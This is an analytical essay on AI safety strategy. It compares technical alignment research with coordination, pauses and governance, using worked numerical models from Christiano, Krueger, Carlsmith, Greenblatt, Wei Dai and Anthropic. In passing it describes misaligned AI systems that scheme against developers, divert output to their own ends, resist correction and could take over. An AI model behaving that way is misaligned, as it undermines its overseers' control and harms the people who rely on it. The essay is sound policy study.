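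An alignment researcher answered him by comparing alignment research to biosafety. Inventing the highest level of laboratory containment was not a waste of time just because some laboratories study dangerous viruses with inadequate precautions. The researcher argued that one group should develop the precautions and make them cheap, while another persuades laboratories to use them. The researcher also denied that people in the field believe alignment is sufficient, since practically all of them talk about governance too. Casper replied that he had nothing against alignment solutions, but that frontier companies and their allies gave them more attention than their usefulness justified.

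Another commenter thought this picture would be out of date within a few decades, because systems much more intelligent than people would transform today's institutions. The commenter also thought most coordination problems are "things you can solve by being smarter". The payoff table gives some reason to doubt this. A and B race because of their incentives, even if both understand their situation perfectly. Smarter systems could help them design an agreement or detect cheating, but A and B would still have to want an agreement before either had won.

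Großmann and Casper do not support the same policy as MIRI. MIRI's website, as Großmann quotes it, calls for stopping AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. Großmann criticises MIRI for treating alignment as a problem people can solve once and for all. He fears that waiting for a solution that may never come will delay measures that are already needed. He would spend the money now on reducing harm and making institutions more resilient.

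### When partial progress adds to the danger

Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, argues that technical progress can also do harm, because of what he calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to use a badly aligned system, since it does not do what they ask. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful and people have a strong incentive to deploy it, although it still makes mistakes and nobody understands it well enough to trust it. The danger falls again only when alignment becomes very good.

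An example with invented numbers shows how the ditch arises. Suppose 100 developers can each build a system. If the systems are so unreliable that no one deploys them, the risk is zero. Now suppose better alignment reduces each system's chance of causing a disaster to 1 percent, and 80 developers deploy. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 55 percent. If research cuts the chance to 1 in 100,000 per system, all 100 developers can deploy with a total risk of about 0.1 percent.

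Developers build dangerous systems because they keep the profit and share the risk with everyone else. Krueger imagines a system that earns its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. Many people would accept that risk to their own lives for far less money, but across a world population of about eight billion, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Krueger thinks that if such systems existed, we would probably all die very quickly. At those odds, though, it would take almost 700,000 independent gambles for the chance of disaster to reach 50%, so his conclusion requires either a great many owners or worse odds.

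The ditch is a good argument for rules about deployment, because a rule could keep partly aligned systems out of use until they improve. It is not clearly an argument for putting coordination before research, because only research leads to the far side, and someone who thinks the far side is close might want to cross as fast as possible. Krueger's argument is most persuasive to people who already accept the argument from time.

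Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, reach a more extreme conclusion. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling, so giving it to her replaces a few broken bones with a possible death. The philosophers think safety measures for AI may work like the chalk, and their argument has four premises:

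1. A safety failure will occur. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise to reject. They do not extend it to things like aircraft maintenance checklists, which don't obviously make aircraft more dangerous over time.

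An optimist rejects the first premise and expects safety to improve faster than the danger grows. If an early failure does damage *d*, a late failure does damage *D*, and a safety measure has probability *p* of preventing failure altogether, the measure is worth having when (1 − *p*) × *D* is less than *d*. If the late failure is twice as bad, *p* has to be above 50 percent, and if it is a hundred times as bad, above 99 percent. The philosophers doubt that anyone can make *p* that high, because safety measures depend on fallible people and get harder to improve as they approach perfection. They add that even if safety usually stays ahead of danger, it may briefly fall behind, and a later lapse does more damage.

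Other replies accept that failure is coming. One is that developers could limit the damage, as a climber's friends might put cushions on the ground. Cappelen and colleagues answer that large harms are hard to contain and lost lives cannot be restored, although they admit that some measures would both prevent failures and reduce their harm, as handles fixed to the rock would for the climber. Another reply is that people learn from failures. A large first failure might even end all AI development, while a small one would be forgotten. Cappelen and colleagues call this reply somewhat naive but concede that they have no decisive argument against it.

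The climber's early fall helps her only because it ends the climb. An AI accident that kills 10,000 people might not end AI development, and the developers who carried on would then build more dangerous systems without the safety measures. If so, the inequality above is wrong, because it counts the early failure as the total damage. The philosophers' comparison also leaves out the option that people who put coordination first care about most, which is to halt development, though they mention a ban on certain AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. If a halt is possible, it avoids the late failure without requiring anyone to neglect safety or wait for an accident. If it is impossible, the case for withholding safety measures still requires near-certainty that they will fail.

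### Enforcement and the concentration of power

Whoever can stop everyone else from building advanced AI has a great deal of power. A critic of long pauses argued in 2023 that a halt lasting more than a few decades would probably need something close to a world government, and plausibly a global police state. Countries would otherwise have an incentive to defect, as they do with taxes on capital. Most governments would like a minimum tax, but a small country can attract money by undercutting the others. The rewards for building AI during a pause would be far larger.

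The critic also expected enforcement to become more intrusive as training became cheaper. On one estimate of the computing power of the human brain, people might eventually train a human-level system for about $1 million at 2023 prices. The price of computation has historically halved every two to three years, so if an international ban made computer chips ten times as expensive, they would return to their earlier price in seven to ten years. Better algorithms would shorten this. One estimate for image recognition, with wide uncertainty, is that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every nine months. If both trends continued, they would cancel the tenfold increase in about two years.

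Controls on hardware would therefore not last long unless governments also restricted research. MIRI reached the same conclusion, and its agreement both limits the scale of training and prohibits some kinds of AI research. But to enforce a ban on research, governments have to find out what scientists are working on, which is much closer to policing thought than inspecting a data centre is.

The power might also outlast its purpose. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research quickly, but Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a permanent exit from nuclear energy. A pause on AI could easily become permanent too, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe, and officials might keep extending the pause until someone could.

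People who favour coordination can reply that a race concentrates power too. Krueger imagines everybody waking up tomorrow a thousand times smarter, which resembles AI aligned to its users, and he thinks the result might look a little like anarchy. He also imagines only Sam Altman waking up a million times smarter, which resembles AI aligned to its developer, and he calls the result extreme concentration of power. Casper finds it convenient for companies that the alignment goals they describe as necessary to prevent catastrophe could also bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions.

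This objection depends more on how long a halt lasts than on whether there is one. As long as frontier training needs enormous data centres, inspectors can watch a small number of buildings, and ordinary people need not notice. A halt of five or ten years might need little more than that, while one of fifty years might need the kind of surveillance the critic describes. The critic grants that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he does not think the evidence for such a catastrophe is strong enough. An off switch of the kind MIRI proposed may be less of a compromise than it looks, because a government that can shut down any AI project has gained power even if it never uses it.

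### Agreements that fail or leak

An agreement might never come about, and if it does, someone may cheat. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would find it hard to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work, and *Pacing the Frontier* says that the tools for a coordinated slowdown don't exist yet. Its request partly answers these objections, because it is an argument for building the tools before anyone has to rely on them.

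In a memo updated in October 2026, MIRI collects Chinese statements in favour of global AI governance, dating back to at least 2017, to answer those who think China would never take part. These statements show a willingness to talk, but they are weak evidence that China would accept foreign inspectors or give up a lead.

Unlike a tax haven, which does not put itself in danger by attracting money, a country that builds a system it cannot control endangers its own people as well as everybody else. A government that believed this would have less reason to cheat than one that saw only the reward, so persuading governments of the danger could make an agreement more stable as well as more likely.

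An agreement that some developers evade can still give safety researchers more time. If it slows the leading developers by five years and a secret project by only two, researchers gain at least two years. But it also adds risk if the secret project is more careless than the companies it overtakes. MIRI expects most efforts to reach such an agreement to fail, but thinks governments should lay the groundwork anyway because they might suddenly want one after a serious accident that doesn't cause extinction.

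### A pause without a research plan

A pause merely delays disaster unless someone uses the extra time well. Some people fear that faster chips would cause a sudden jump when a pause ends, but Krueger replies that a much larger jump is coming anyway. Developers now take weeks to discuss results and decide what to do next, and an AI system that improves itself could make the same decisions in milliseconds. Any developer careful enough to keep people involved will fall behind one that removes them, and he expects the resulting speedup to dwarf the effect of spare chips. His reply shows why developers would also need to coordinate after a pause, but it doesn't cover what researchers should do during one.

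MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent, and it has an unusual plan for using the time. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should not attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human cognition, or copy human minds into computers, and let the smarter people who result work out alignment. Soares also thinks this plan would be easier to administer. Regulators would struggle to decide when it had become safe to resume building AI, but they could judge much more easily whether human enhancement had worked.

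Readers of MIRI's announcement raised two problems with this plan. Copying a mind may be many decades away, so the plan would require a long halt, the kind that is hardest to enforce. An enhanced person with enormous power might also cause a catastrophe by accident or might not share other people's values, so the alignment problem could return in human form. Another reader thought copied minds were still much more likely to be safe than AI systems, because they would work and act more like human minds.

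A critic of MIRI's 2025 agreement preferred to let developers continue whenever they could make a credible case that their safeguards would contain a system, even a misaligned one. The critic's main complaint was that the agreement would slow safety research on systems like today's, and so left no good way to end the pause. MIRI would answer that such research has mostly avoided the central difficulties, so the world loses little by slowing it. If MIRI is wrong about that, its agreement would delay some of the work that could end the pause.

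## The case that progress on one problem makes up for weakness on the other

In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay he wrote on the website Arbital in the mid-2010s, Paul Christiano, whose offer of research funding led to the dispute of 2018, argues that any solution needs both technical and social progress, but that strength in one can compensate for weakness in the other. If safe systems are almost as good as unsafe ones, a little coordination may be enough to keep the unsafe ones out of use, but if they are far worse, coordination must be very strong. Christiano therefore treats technical success as a matter of degree, while the arguments for putting one problem first mostly treat a technical solution as something researchers either find or don't.

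### Measuring efficiency and safety

*Paul Christiano's AI control blog* (2016) was about designing "safe, efficient AI systems", and his essay gives a rough measure of each quality. A system's efficiency is the cost of the cheapest system that can do the same task, divided by the system's own cost. If the cheapest costs $1, a safe system that costs $10 is 10 percent efficient, which is a tenfold efficiency gap, and a safe system that costs $1.11 is 90 percent efficient.

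Human labour is one reason for a gap. A company that has people check an AI system's decisions must pay them and wait for their answers, and as AI gets cheaper, their work makes up more of the total cost. Christiano concludes that in the long run, efficient systems must need almost no human labour.

Christiano measures safety as the share of a system's output that its user can expect to capture, while the rest goes to other ends the system pursues. A system that is 70 percent safe might divert 30 percent of what it produces, or it might have a 30 percent chance of diverting everything. He notes that many futurists expect real systems to be either almost completely safe or almost completely unsafe, which the measure can handle by averaging over the two possibilities.

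In his simple model, output is proportional to efficiency, and safety is the share of output that goes to the user. Suppose full efficiency produces 100 units. A careful system that is 60 percent efficient and completely safe gives its user 60 units. A careless one that is fully efficient but only 70 percent safe gives her 70 and diverts 30 to other ends. A user who cares only about her own return will choose the careless system, much as an owner might tolerate a manager who takes a large cut but runs the business well.

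More generally, she will prefer the careless system whenever its safety is higher than the careful one's efficiency. If safe systems are only 10 percent efficient, she does better with an unsafe one that diverts 80 percent of its output, because it still leaves her 20 percent. If safe systems are 90 percent efficient, she will choose an unsafe one only if it leaves her more than 90 percent. Making safe systems more efficient therefore wins over users who don't care about safety for its own sake. It may not win over everybody, since Christiano expects that some people could share an unsafe system's goals, or value the spread of intelligence whatever it is used for.

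### How a gap compounds

One user's choice of AI system affects everyone else. If unsafe systems are more productive than safe ones, people who invest in them have more to reinvest, so those systems control a growing share of the world's resources. Christiano thinks humanity would gradually lose influence this way, faster if the productivity gap is larger.

He estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage would increase the relative influence of unsafe investments by between 30 and 1,000 times per decade. The range depends on whether the tenfold advantage applies to the average rate of economic growth or to the rate of return on other investments. He doesn't show the calculation, but a simple reconstruction gives the same figures. Suppose safe investments grow continuously at a rate *g* per year, and unsafe ones grow ten times as fast, at 10*g*. The difference is 9*g*, so over ten years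 the unsafe investments grow relative to the safe ones by a factor of

exp(9 × *g* × 10),

where exp(*x*) means the number 2.718 raised to the power *x*. The factor is about 30 if *g* is 3.8 percent and about 1,000 if *g* is 7.7 percent, which are plausible rates for economic growth and for returns on capital. If unsafe systems began with a thousandth of the world's resources, they would have about 3 percent after ten years at the lower rate and about half at the higher.

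A small efficiency gap has a much smaller effect. If safe systems are 90 percent efficient, unsafe ones are about 1.11 times as productive, so the 9 in the formula becomes 0.11. The relative influence of unsafe investments then rises by only 4 to 9 percent per decade. AI might make everything grow faster, and the same change would then take less time. But even after safe investments had grown a thousandfold, the relative size of unsafe ones would only have slightly more than doubled.

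People may find it hard to win back influence they have lost to AI systems. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared a misaligned AI system to a bad employee. He imagined machines doing nearly all the intellectual work, as if there were ten bad employees for every human. He thought social arrangements might still keep those systems from achieving their goals, but that society would have put itself in a very bad position. For example, a country that relied on such systems to run its economy could not easily dismiss them all.

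### How large a gap society can handle

The size of the gap would not matter if people could ensure that nobody invested in unsafe systems. In practice, a larger gap makes coordination harder because it gives everyone a stronger incentive to cheat, gives governments less time to respond, and allows a smaller number of cheaters to do serious damage. In the payoff table for developers A and B, a larger gap would raise the reward for racing alone.

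The more a company saves by doing a job unsafely, the larger the fine needed to deter it. Suppose a job costs $100 million to do safely and $90 million to do unsafely. If inspectors catch one cheat in five, a fine of $50 million cancels the average gain from cheating. If the unsafe method costs only $10 million, the fine has to be $450 million, 45 times what the company spent on the job. Many companies could not pay that, and some would move somewhere without inspectors.

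Christiano includes several kinds of action under "social" solutions, and thinks they can cope with gaps of different sizes:

- AI researchers might coordinate informally. Christiano expects them to be happier working on projects that they think contribute to human welfare, which would put unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage. He thinks this could cover a small gap, but is unsure about a large one.
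- Governments might restrict unsafe AI. Christiano would be surprised if international coordination could block systems many times more efficient than the safe ones, given how countries have handled problems like nuclear disarmament. A modest gap might not need an international agreement, because the most efficient jurisdictions could act by themselves. A developer who saves 10 percent by ignoring safety gains nothing by moving to a country where everything else costs 20 percent more.
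- A single safety-conscious project might get far enough ahead to use safe but inefficient AI without being overtaken, and keep its lead until somebody builds AI that is both safe and efficient. Christiano doubts that an early project could take over the world, or that it would be desirable, except in unusual situations.

He concludes that society has a good chance of handling a 10 percent gap but probably could not handle a tenfold one. These are his judgements, and neither the formula nor any historical data establishes them. The formula gives how fast unsafe systems would gain ground if nobody interfered, but it doesn't measure how well governments would interfere.

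### Where technical progress is worth most

Most of the value of technical research therefore comes from raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10 percent to 90 percent. Christiano thinks this matters more than going from 1 percent to 10 percent, because society would probably fail at either of those levels. He also thinks researchers need not focus on reaching 100 percent.

The table gives invented probabilities that society copes at each level of efficiency. The last column shows what would happen if stronger institutions improved society's chances of coping with a tenfold gap.

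| Efficiency of safe systems | Chance that society copes, weak institutions | Chance that society copes, stronger institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 5% | 25% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

With weak institutions, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 percent adds 3 percentage points to the chance of success, raising it from 10 to 90 percent adds 75, and raising it from 90 to 100 percent adds 10. A researcher should therefore aim for 90 percent, unless getting from 10 to 90 percent is more than 25 times as hard as getting from 1 to 10 percent.

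With stronger institutions, going from 1 to 10 percent adds 23 points and going from 10 to 90 percent adds 55, so the second step is now only about 2.4 times as valuable as the first. If it takes five times as much work, the researcher should start with the first step. She might develop a clumsy safety method that makes systems ten times as expensive, perhaps because people have to check every important decision. Nearly everybody would ignore her method if institutions were weak, but with stronger ones governments would have a fair chance of making developers use it.

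Two things are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. In this example, stronger institutions reduce the value of research that raises efficiency from 10 to 90 percent, so institutions and research are partial substitutes over that range. But stronger institutions increase the value of getting from 1 to 10 percent, because an inefficient method is useful only if somebody can enforce it, so over that range they are complements. Whether better institutions make research less urgent therefore depends on which improvement the research is likely to produce.

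The value of work on institutions also depends on how research turns out. Suppose safe systems are equally likely to end up 10 percent or 90 percent efficient. Strengthening institutions as in the table then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, because it helps only in the 10 percent case. If researchers were certain to reach 90 percent, it would add nothing. In reality, stronger institutions would probably improve society's chances at every level of efficiency, so the example exaggerates the contrast.

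### Allowing for how hard the problem turns out to be

Nobody knows how efficient safe systems can be, and the answer is partly out of our control. *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), separates the difficulty of the problem from how well people respond to it. The *problem profile* is the set of technical facts that determine how hard alignment is, such as which training methods produce systems that scheme against their developers, and how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping an AI agent's reasoning readable to humans. People can discover these facts but not change them. The *competence profile* is the range of problem profiles that our civilisation would survive, which depends on what people do, including technical research and coordination.

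The chance of avoiding disaster is a sum over all the problem profiles we might face:

P(avoid failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(avoid failure given that profile).

For each profile, we multiply the chance that it is the real one by the chance of coping if it is, and then add the results. Here is a sum with three profiles and invented numbers:

| Problem profile | Chance that it is the real one | Chance of coping now | With more research | With more restraint |
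|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Medium | 40% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Hard | 20% | 5% | 5% | 25% |

The chance of avoiding failure is now 53 percent, and either more research or more restraint would raise it to 61 percent. If we give the hard profile a 40 percent chance and the easy one 20 percent, research still adds 8 points but restraint adds 12. If we give the hard profile 10 percent and the easy one 50 percent, research adds 8 points and restraint adds 6. Two people can agree about what research and restraint would achieve under each profile, yet set different priorities because they disagree about how hard alignment probably is.

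Carlsmith wants people to choose whatever improves this sum the most, rather than try to be safe whatever the facts turn out to be. He gives examples of overreach on both sides. Researchers who insist on "provably safe" systems may neglect ordinary methods that would help more, and campaigners who prepare for a world in which anybody can turn an old iPhone into a superintelligence may end up supporting very coercive global government. But he finds it disturbingly plausible that the problem is extremely hard, and thinks it is well worth improving our chances in that case too.

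In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) describes five plans, A to E, for progressively lower levels of institutional support. He estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, rising to 75 percent under Plan E. In Plan D, a small team inside a company gets limited computing power for reducing risk. In Plan E there is almost no dedicated effort, so the priority is to increase political will. Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D. The risk figures are one person's estimates, but they imply that institutional support could reduce the risk roughly tenfold.

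### Keeping capabilities within a safe range

Carlsmith explains competence by comparing a developer's *capability frontier*, the most powerful system it has built or deployed, with its *safety range*, the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. Safety progress extends the range, and capability restraint keeps the frontier inside it. Developers also need *risk evaluation* to determine where the frontier and the range are and where the next step would take them.

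Suppose that, on an invented scale of capability, the frontier is at level 4 and rises three levels a year, while the safe range extends to level 6 and grows by two levels a year. The frontier will leave the safe range after two years. Developers can prevent this by speeding up safety research to three levels a year, slowing capabilities to two, or bringing both to two and a half. In this sense research and restraint are interchangeable, although one may be much easier than the other.

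Technical safety and social coordination are less interchangeable if people also want the benefits of superintelligence, since a ban cannot provide those. Carlsmith uses "costly non-failure" to mean keeping control of AI but giving up some of the main benefits, and "victory" to mean keeping control and getting the benefits too. Victory requires enough safety progress to make superintelligence safe to develop, and enough restraint to avoid unsafe development until then.

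Christiano's model leaves out risk evaluation, and a mistake in evaluating risk can defeat good research and sincere restraint. Carlsmith imagines explorers in a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. They have a lamp that melts the slime, and they can stop walking, but their flashlight is weak. An explorer who can't see the slime doesn't know when to use the lamp or when to stop. In the example above, a developer that overestimates its safety range by one level will cross the boundary a year before it expects to. Better tests for dangerous capabilities would show where to direct both research and restraint.

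Each developer has its own frontier and safety range, and one careless developer can create a danger that careful ones avoided. Carlsmith points out that developers can help one another by publishing safety research, sharing tests and agreeing on limits. Some technical work therefore spreads through cooperation between developers, since a method kept inside one company extends only that company's safety range.

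### Gaps that are larger than they look

A 10 percent difference in cost can make a much larger difference in profit. Suppose a safe service costs $100 to provide, an unsafe one costs $90, and customers pay $95 for either. The unsafe provider makes $5, while the safe one loses $5. Because software is easy to copy, the cheaper provider may also be able to serve the whole market. Competition could then drive out safe systems long before the slow compounding in Christiano's model would.

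This effect depends on selling to many customers, so the unsafe provider is easier to notice. Governments could tax it or require every provider to pay for the same safety measures. A secret project escapes such rules, but it also earns less from trade, so its 10 percent advantage stays closer to 10 percent. The effect gives companies more reason to cheat, but it doesn't follow that governments could do nothing about it.

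Delay can also widen the gap. A safe system might cost no more to run than an unsafe one but take six months longer to prepare. Measures of efficiency should therefore count lost time, which matters most when the race between developers is close.

### Very fast progress

Christiano discusses one exception to his conclusion in a postscript on "foom", the idea that AI might go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in days or weeks. The first developer might then take over the world before anyone caught up, so nobody else would have to coordinate. A less efficient safe system might also be good enough. If an unsafe system could take over in one week, a safe system with a tenth of its efficiency might take ten weeks.

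This works only if the developer's nearest rival is far enough behind. If the rival would use the unsafe system, the leader needs a head start of less than a day at 90 percent efficiency, more than nine weeks at 10 percent, and almost two years at 1 percent. Someone who expects such rapid progress and a comfortable lead should therefore care much more about getting from 0.001 percent to 10 percent efficiency. Someone who expects a close race should still want safe systems that are nearly as good as unsafe ones. Christiano does not think such rapid progress is very likely.

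### Danger that appears above a threshold

In the compounding model, a small amount of unsafe investment is a small problem that grows. But if a single sufficiently capable system could cause an irreversible disaster, its share of the world's resources would hardly matter. Suppose 1,000 developers can build systems above the dangerous level. Because safe systems are nearly as efficient as unsafe ones, 990 developers choose them, but ten choose unsafe systems. If each unsafe system independently has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 65 percent, even though 99 percent of developers chose safe systems.

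Technical progress substitutes less well for coordination in this case, because the last few developers may have reasons other than cost for holding out. Either an inspector has to stop them all, or other people need defences that can withstand the systems they build. Partial technical progress might even increase the danger if it makes imperfect systems attractive to deploy, as in Krueger's "ditch of danger".

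A threshold can also make coordination easier if it is high and people know where it is. Governments could then ignore most AI systems and watch only the few developers close to the dangerous level. Risk evaluation is especially valuable for this reason. If nobody knows where the threshold is, governments must either restrict many harmless systems or risk missing a dangerous one. Christiano cautions against relying on conclusions that are very sensitive to his simple model, since many unsafe systems may not fit it.

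### Harms to people other than the user

Christiano's measure of safety divides a system's output between its user and other ends, and leaves out the harm the system does to other people. A system could score perfectly on both efficiency and safety while earning its user $100 and doing $300 of damage to others. More technical progress of this kind would only make the damage easier to do, so it cannot replace the rules that Korinek and Balwit want for social alignment.

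Some harms also come from the combined effects of many AI systems. The AI researcher Andrew Critch worries that the world could become so hard to understand that people can no longer follow important international developments or hold the global economy accountable for keeping them alive and happy. AI systems that represented people's interests well could help them understand what was happening, and building such systems is an ordinary alignment problem. But each person's assistant might still recommend joining a profitable arrangement that nobody understands, just as the aligned advisers would tell developers A and B to race.

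Progress can also come too late to make up for earlier neglect. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* grants that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that rapid progress brings, but expects other problems to arrive first. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power after AGI, also require early work. Countries may be willing to share power while none of them knows who will reach AGI first, but a country that already has an aligned superintelligence has much less to gain from an agreement.

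## The case for technical research as a source of evidence that alignment is infeasible

Alignment research can be useful even if it never produces a solution. If capable people work on the problem for years, fail, and can explain why, governments have a better reason to restrain AI development. Someone who expects alignment to fail and favors coordination might still want more technical research soon.

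Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, made this argument in a 2018 online exchange with Rohin Shah, later first author on Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper. They were discussing how AI systems might harm users even while serving them faithfully, for example by giving people more power than they can handle. Shah was weakly optimistic that people would coordinate to deal with such problems. He felt stuck on technical solutions, but had not tried hard enough to conclude that the problems were too difficult.

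Wei Dai replied that people must either solve the technical problems or "collectively try hard enough to convincingly say that it's too difficult". Otherwise, he asked, who would persuade policymakers to adopt very costly social solutions, or persuade anyone to join a movement to press for them? He thought existing alignment researchers would probably be the first to do so.

### The premises

Applied to the technical alignment problem, the argument has five premises:

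1. Alignment may be infeasible.
2. If it is, only collective restraint can prevent serious harm.
3. Policymakers and social movements will not bear the cost of restraint without convincing evidence that alignment is infeasible.
4. Only technical research can produce that evidence.
5. Producing the evidence, and then persuading people to act on it, takes years.

If all five are true, technical research is urgent even for people who think it will probably fail.

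The fifth premise makes the research urgent, but it can also defeat the argument. As an example with invented numbers, suppose researchers need five years to produce convincing evidence, campaigners need another four to win over governments, and governments need three more to negotiate an agreement and start enforcing it. Research then has to start at least 12 years before anyone builds a dangerous system. If AGI is nine years away, as the median MIRI researcher thought in 2023, the agreement comes three years too late, however good the evidence is. Campaigners who expect AGI that soon have to start campaigning with the evidence they already have.

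The fourth premise is too strong, because a serious accident might convince governments without any research. But someone would still have to work out whether the accident happened because one developer was careless or because nobody knows how to prevent such accidents, and technical research helps to answer that question. Governments could respond to carelessness by enforcing ordinary safety rules, but a problem that nobody can solve might call for a halt.

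### Three senses of "infeasible"

Alignment could be impossible in principle, not achievable in the time available, or not achievable at a competitive cost. These claims need different evidence and justify different kinds of restraint.

| Sense of "infeasible" | Evidence that would support it | Restraint it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | A proof, or an argument that covers every possible method | A permanent ban on systems above some level of capability |
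| Not achievable in the time available | Slow progress on the hardest parts of the problem while capabilities advance quickly | A pause until researchers catch up |
| Not achievable at a competitive cost | Repeated findings that safe systems cost far more or do far less than unsafe ones | Rules that make every developer bear the cost |

Failed research projects mainly support the claim that alignment will not be solved in time. They cannot show that it is impossible in principle, because the next method might work. Impossibility theorems are more direct evidence of that, but only for systems that fit their assumptions. A campaigner who says "impossible" when the evidence supports only "not within ten years" takes an unnecessary risk, because a modest laboratory success could then discredit the whole case for restraint.

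In 2023, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed measuring the second sense as a ratio. The numerator is the number of years it would take to build AGI if the world waited until people were more than 95 percent confident that it was safe. The denominator is the number of years until AGI as things stand. The writer guessed that people who dismiss alignment as a concern implicitly put the ratio at about 1, that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI put it between 1.1 and 1.5, and that many researchers at places like MIRI think it could well be 2 or more, perhaps much more.

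If AGI is ten years away, a ratio of 1.2 means the world needs a two-year delay, and a ratio of 4 means it needs a 30-year delay. A few companies acting together might manage two years, but 30 years would take a treaty that stays in force after most of the governments that signed it are gone. So even people who agree that alignment will take too long have reason to want a better estimate of the time it needs.

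### Evidence of difficulty as a research aim

Wei Dai returned to the subject in *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* (2019), where he proposed "generate evidence of difficulty" as a purpose of research in its own right. He argued that too little caution could end in catastrophe, while too much could mean billions of people die unnecessarily as the world waits for safe methods. He expected decision-makers to ask technical researchers how hard the problem is, but said few researchers had thought about how to produce or communicate an answer. He added that work on a seemingly hopeless problem can be worthwhile because it at least shows how hard that line of research is.

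He listed five forms the evidence could take:

- an official or semi-official consensus of the field
- technical arguments about the difficulty
- experts who can explain the difficulty to a wider audience
- the amount of visible progress for the resources spent
- how optimistic or pessimistic researchers seem when they talk to each other or to outsiders

A minister could quickly learn what most experts believe or how gloomy they sound, but only specialists could check a technical argument. Progress per dollar would be very informative, but no one knows how to measure progress. For example, a thousand papers on making chatbots more polite may bring the field no closer to controlling a system smarter than its developers.

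Also in 2019, Wei Dai read a small sample of private documents by AI governance researchers and was worried that all of them seemed to assume a reasonable investment in safety would make AGI both safe and competitive. On that assumption, the main task was to stop developers from underinvesting. Technical researchers, meanwhile, were suggesting that no feasible investment might achieve this, in which case the world would probably need to stop, limit or slow AI development at some point. If so, governance researchers were preparing the wrong agreement, because a minimum safety standard would be enough only if their assumption held.

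One person who replied had the same impression of governance researchers not closely involved in technical work, except for Bostrom. Another suggested that Wei Dai first convince researchers at the leading organisations, who could then tell their governance colleagues. A third placed themselves about midway between Wei Dai and the typical governance researcher. They gave a 10 percent chance of transformative general AI within 20 years, a 6 percent chance of one that resists correction, and a 5 percent chance of the extreme cooperation Wei Dai thought necessary. They wanted more people to work on extreme cooperation, but were happy for a good share of governance researchers to pursue milder, more likely solutions and build credibility. If someone calls for a worldwide halt too early, people may not listen to them when the evidence arrives.

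The 2023 writer went further than Wei Dai and argued, with about 60 percent confidence in the overall case, that measuring the difficulty of alignment may be among the most important research directions. The writer reasoned that if alignment is very hard and time is short, researchers will not solve it, so they should prioritize discovering this quickly and convincing everyone else. The writer thought this might be much easier than solving alignment. Theories about why powerful systems would become misaligned often imply that weaker systems should sometimes fail in similar ways. Researchers could turn these theories into testable predictions or try to build small systems that show the predicted failures.

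A different approach, which one reader associated with Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah, is to solve the easy problems, move on to harder ones and watch how the rate of progress changes. The reader objected that this works only if researchers are really solving the problems and the difficulty rises smoothly, because a single missing piece could block everything after years of apparent progress. Another reader doubted that teaching a chatbot to say nice things would reveal much about the hard problems.

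### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic built a version of this argument into its public strategy. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios:

- In optimistic scenarios, existing methods are already largely sufficient for alignment, and the main risks are misuse and social disruption.
- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
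- In pessimistic scenarios, AI safety is essentially unsolvable, so people must not build very advanced AI.

Anthropic says that in a pessimistic scenario, its role is to provide as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions can stop dangerous AI. It also mentions a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the world would halt AI progress while safety research continued. The first scenario corresponds to alignment being impossible in principle, and the second to alignment being unachievable in the time available.

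The strategy relies on two kinds of research. "Alignment capabilities" research develops methods for making systems safer, while "alignment science" tests whether those methods work and looks for their limits. Anthropic compares them to a blue team that defends and a red team that attacks. If alignment is infeasible, the blue team's failure would be an important sign of it, and the red team's results would persuade other people. Anthropic writes that it will "desperately need" alignment science to make the case for a halt if the problem is nearly impossible.

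Anthropic also uses this argument to justify building frontier models. It expects that only work with large models will produce compelling evidence of danger from future large models. If so, a company has to build systems close to the dangerous ones before it can warn the world about them, and rivals have time to build similar systems while it gathers the evidence. A government that acted earlier would have to rely on weaker evidence from smaller models.

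These passages were still on Anthropic's website after it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The company has not announced that it is in a pessimistic scenario. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, found that its models have no dangerous coherent misaligned goals, only limited misalignment in certain contexts. Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier is milder than the halt associated with a near-pessimistic scenario.

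Some of Anthropic's researchers treat evidence that alignment is hard as one of the outputs of their work. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) for his colleagues before adapting it for the public. He thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned, but that developers have not yet met the hardest parts of the problem, such as supervising a system whose work people cannot check. He uses Olah's scale, on which alignment could be as hard as building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. Hubinger thinks the evidence so far does not rule out the Apollo level.

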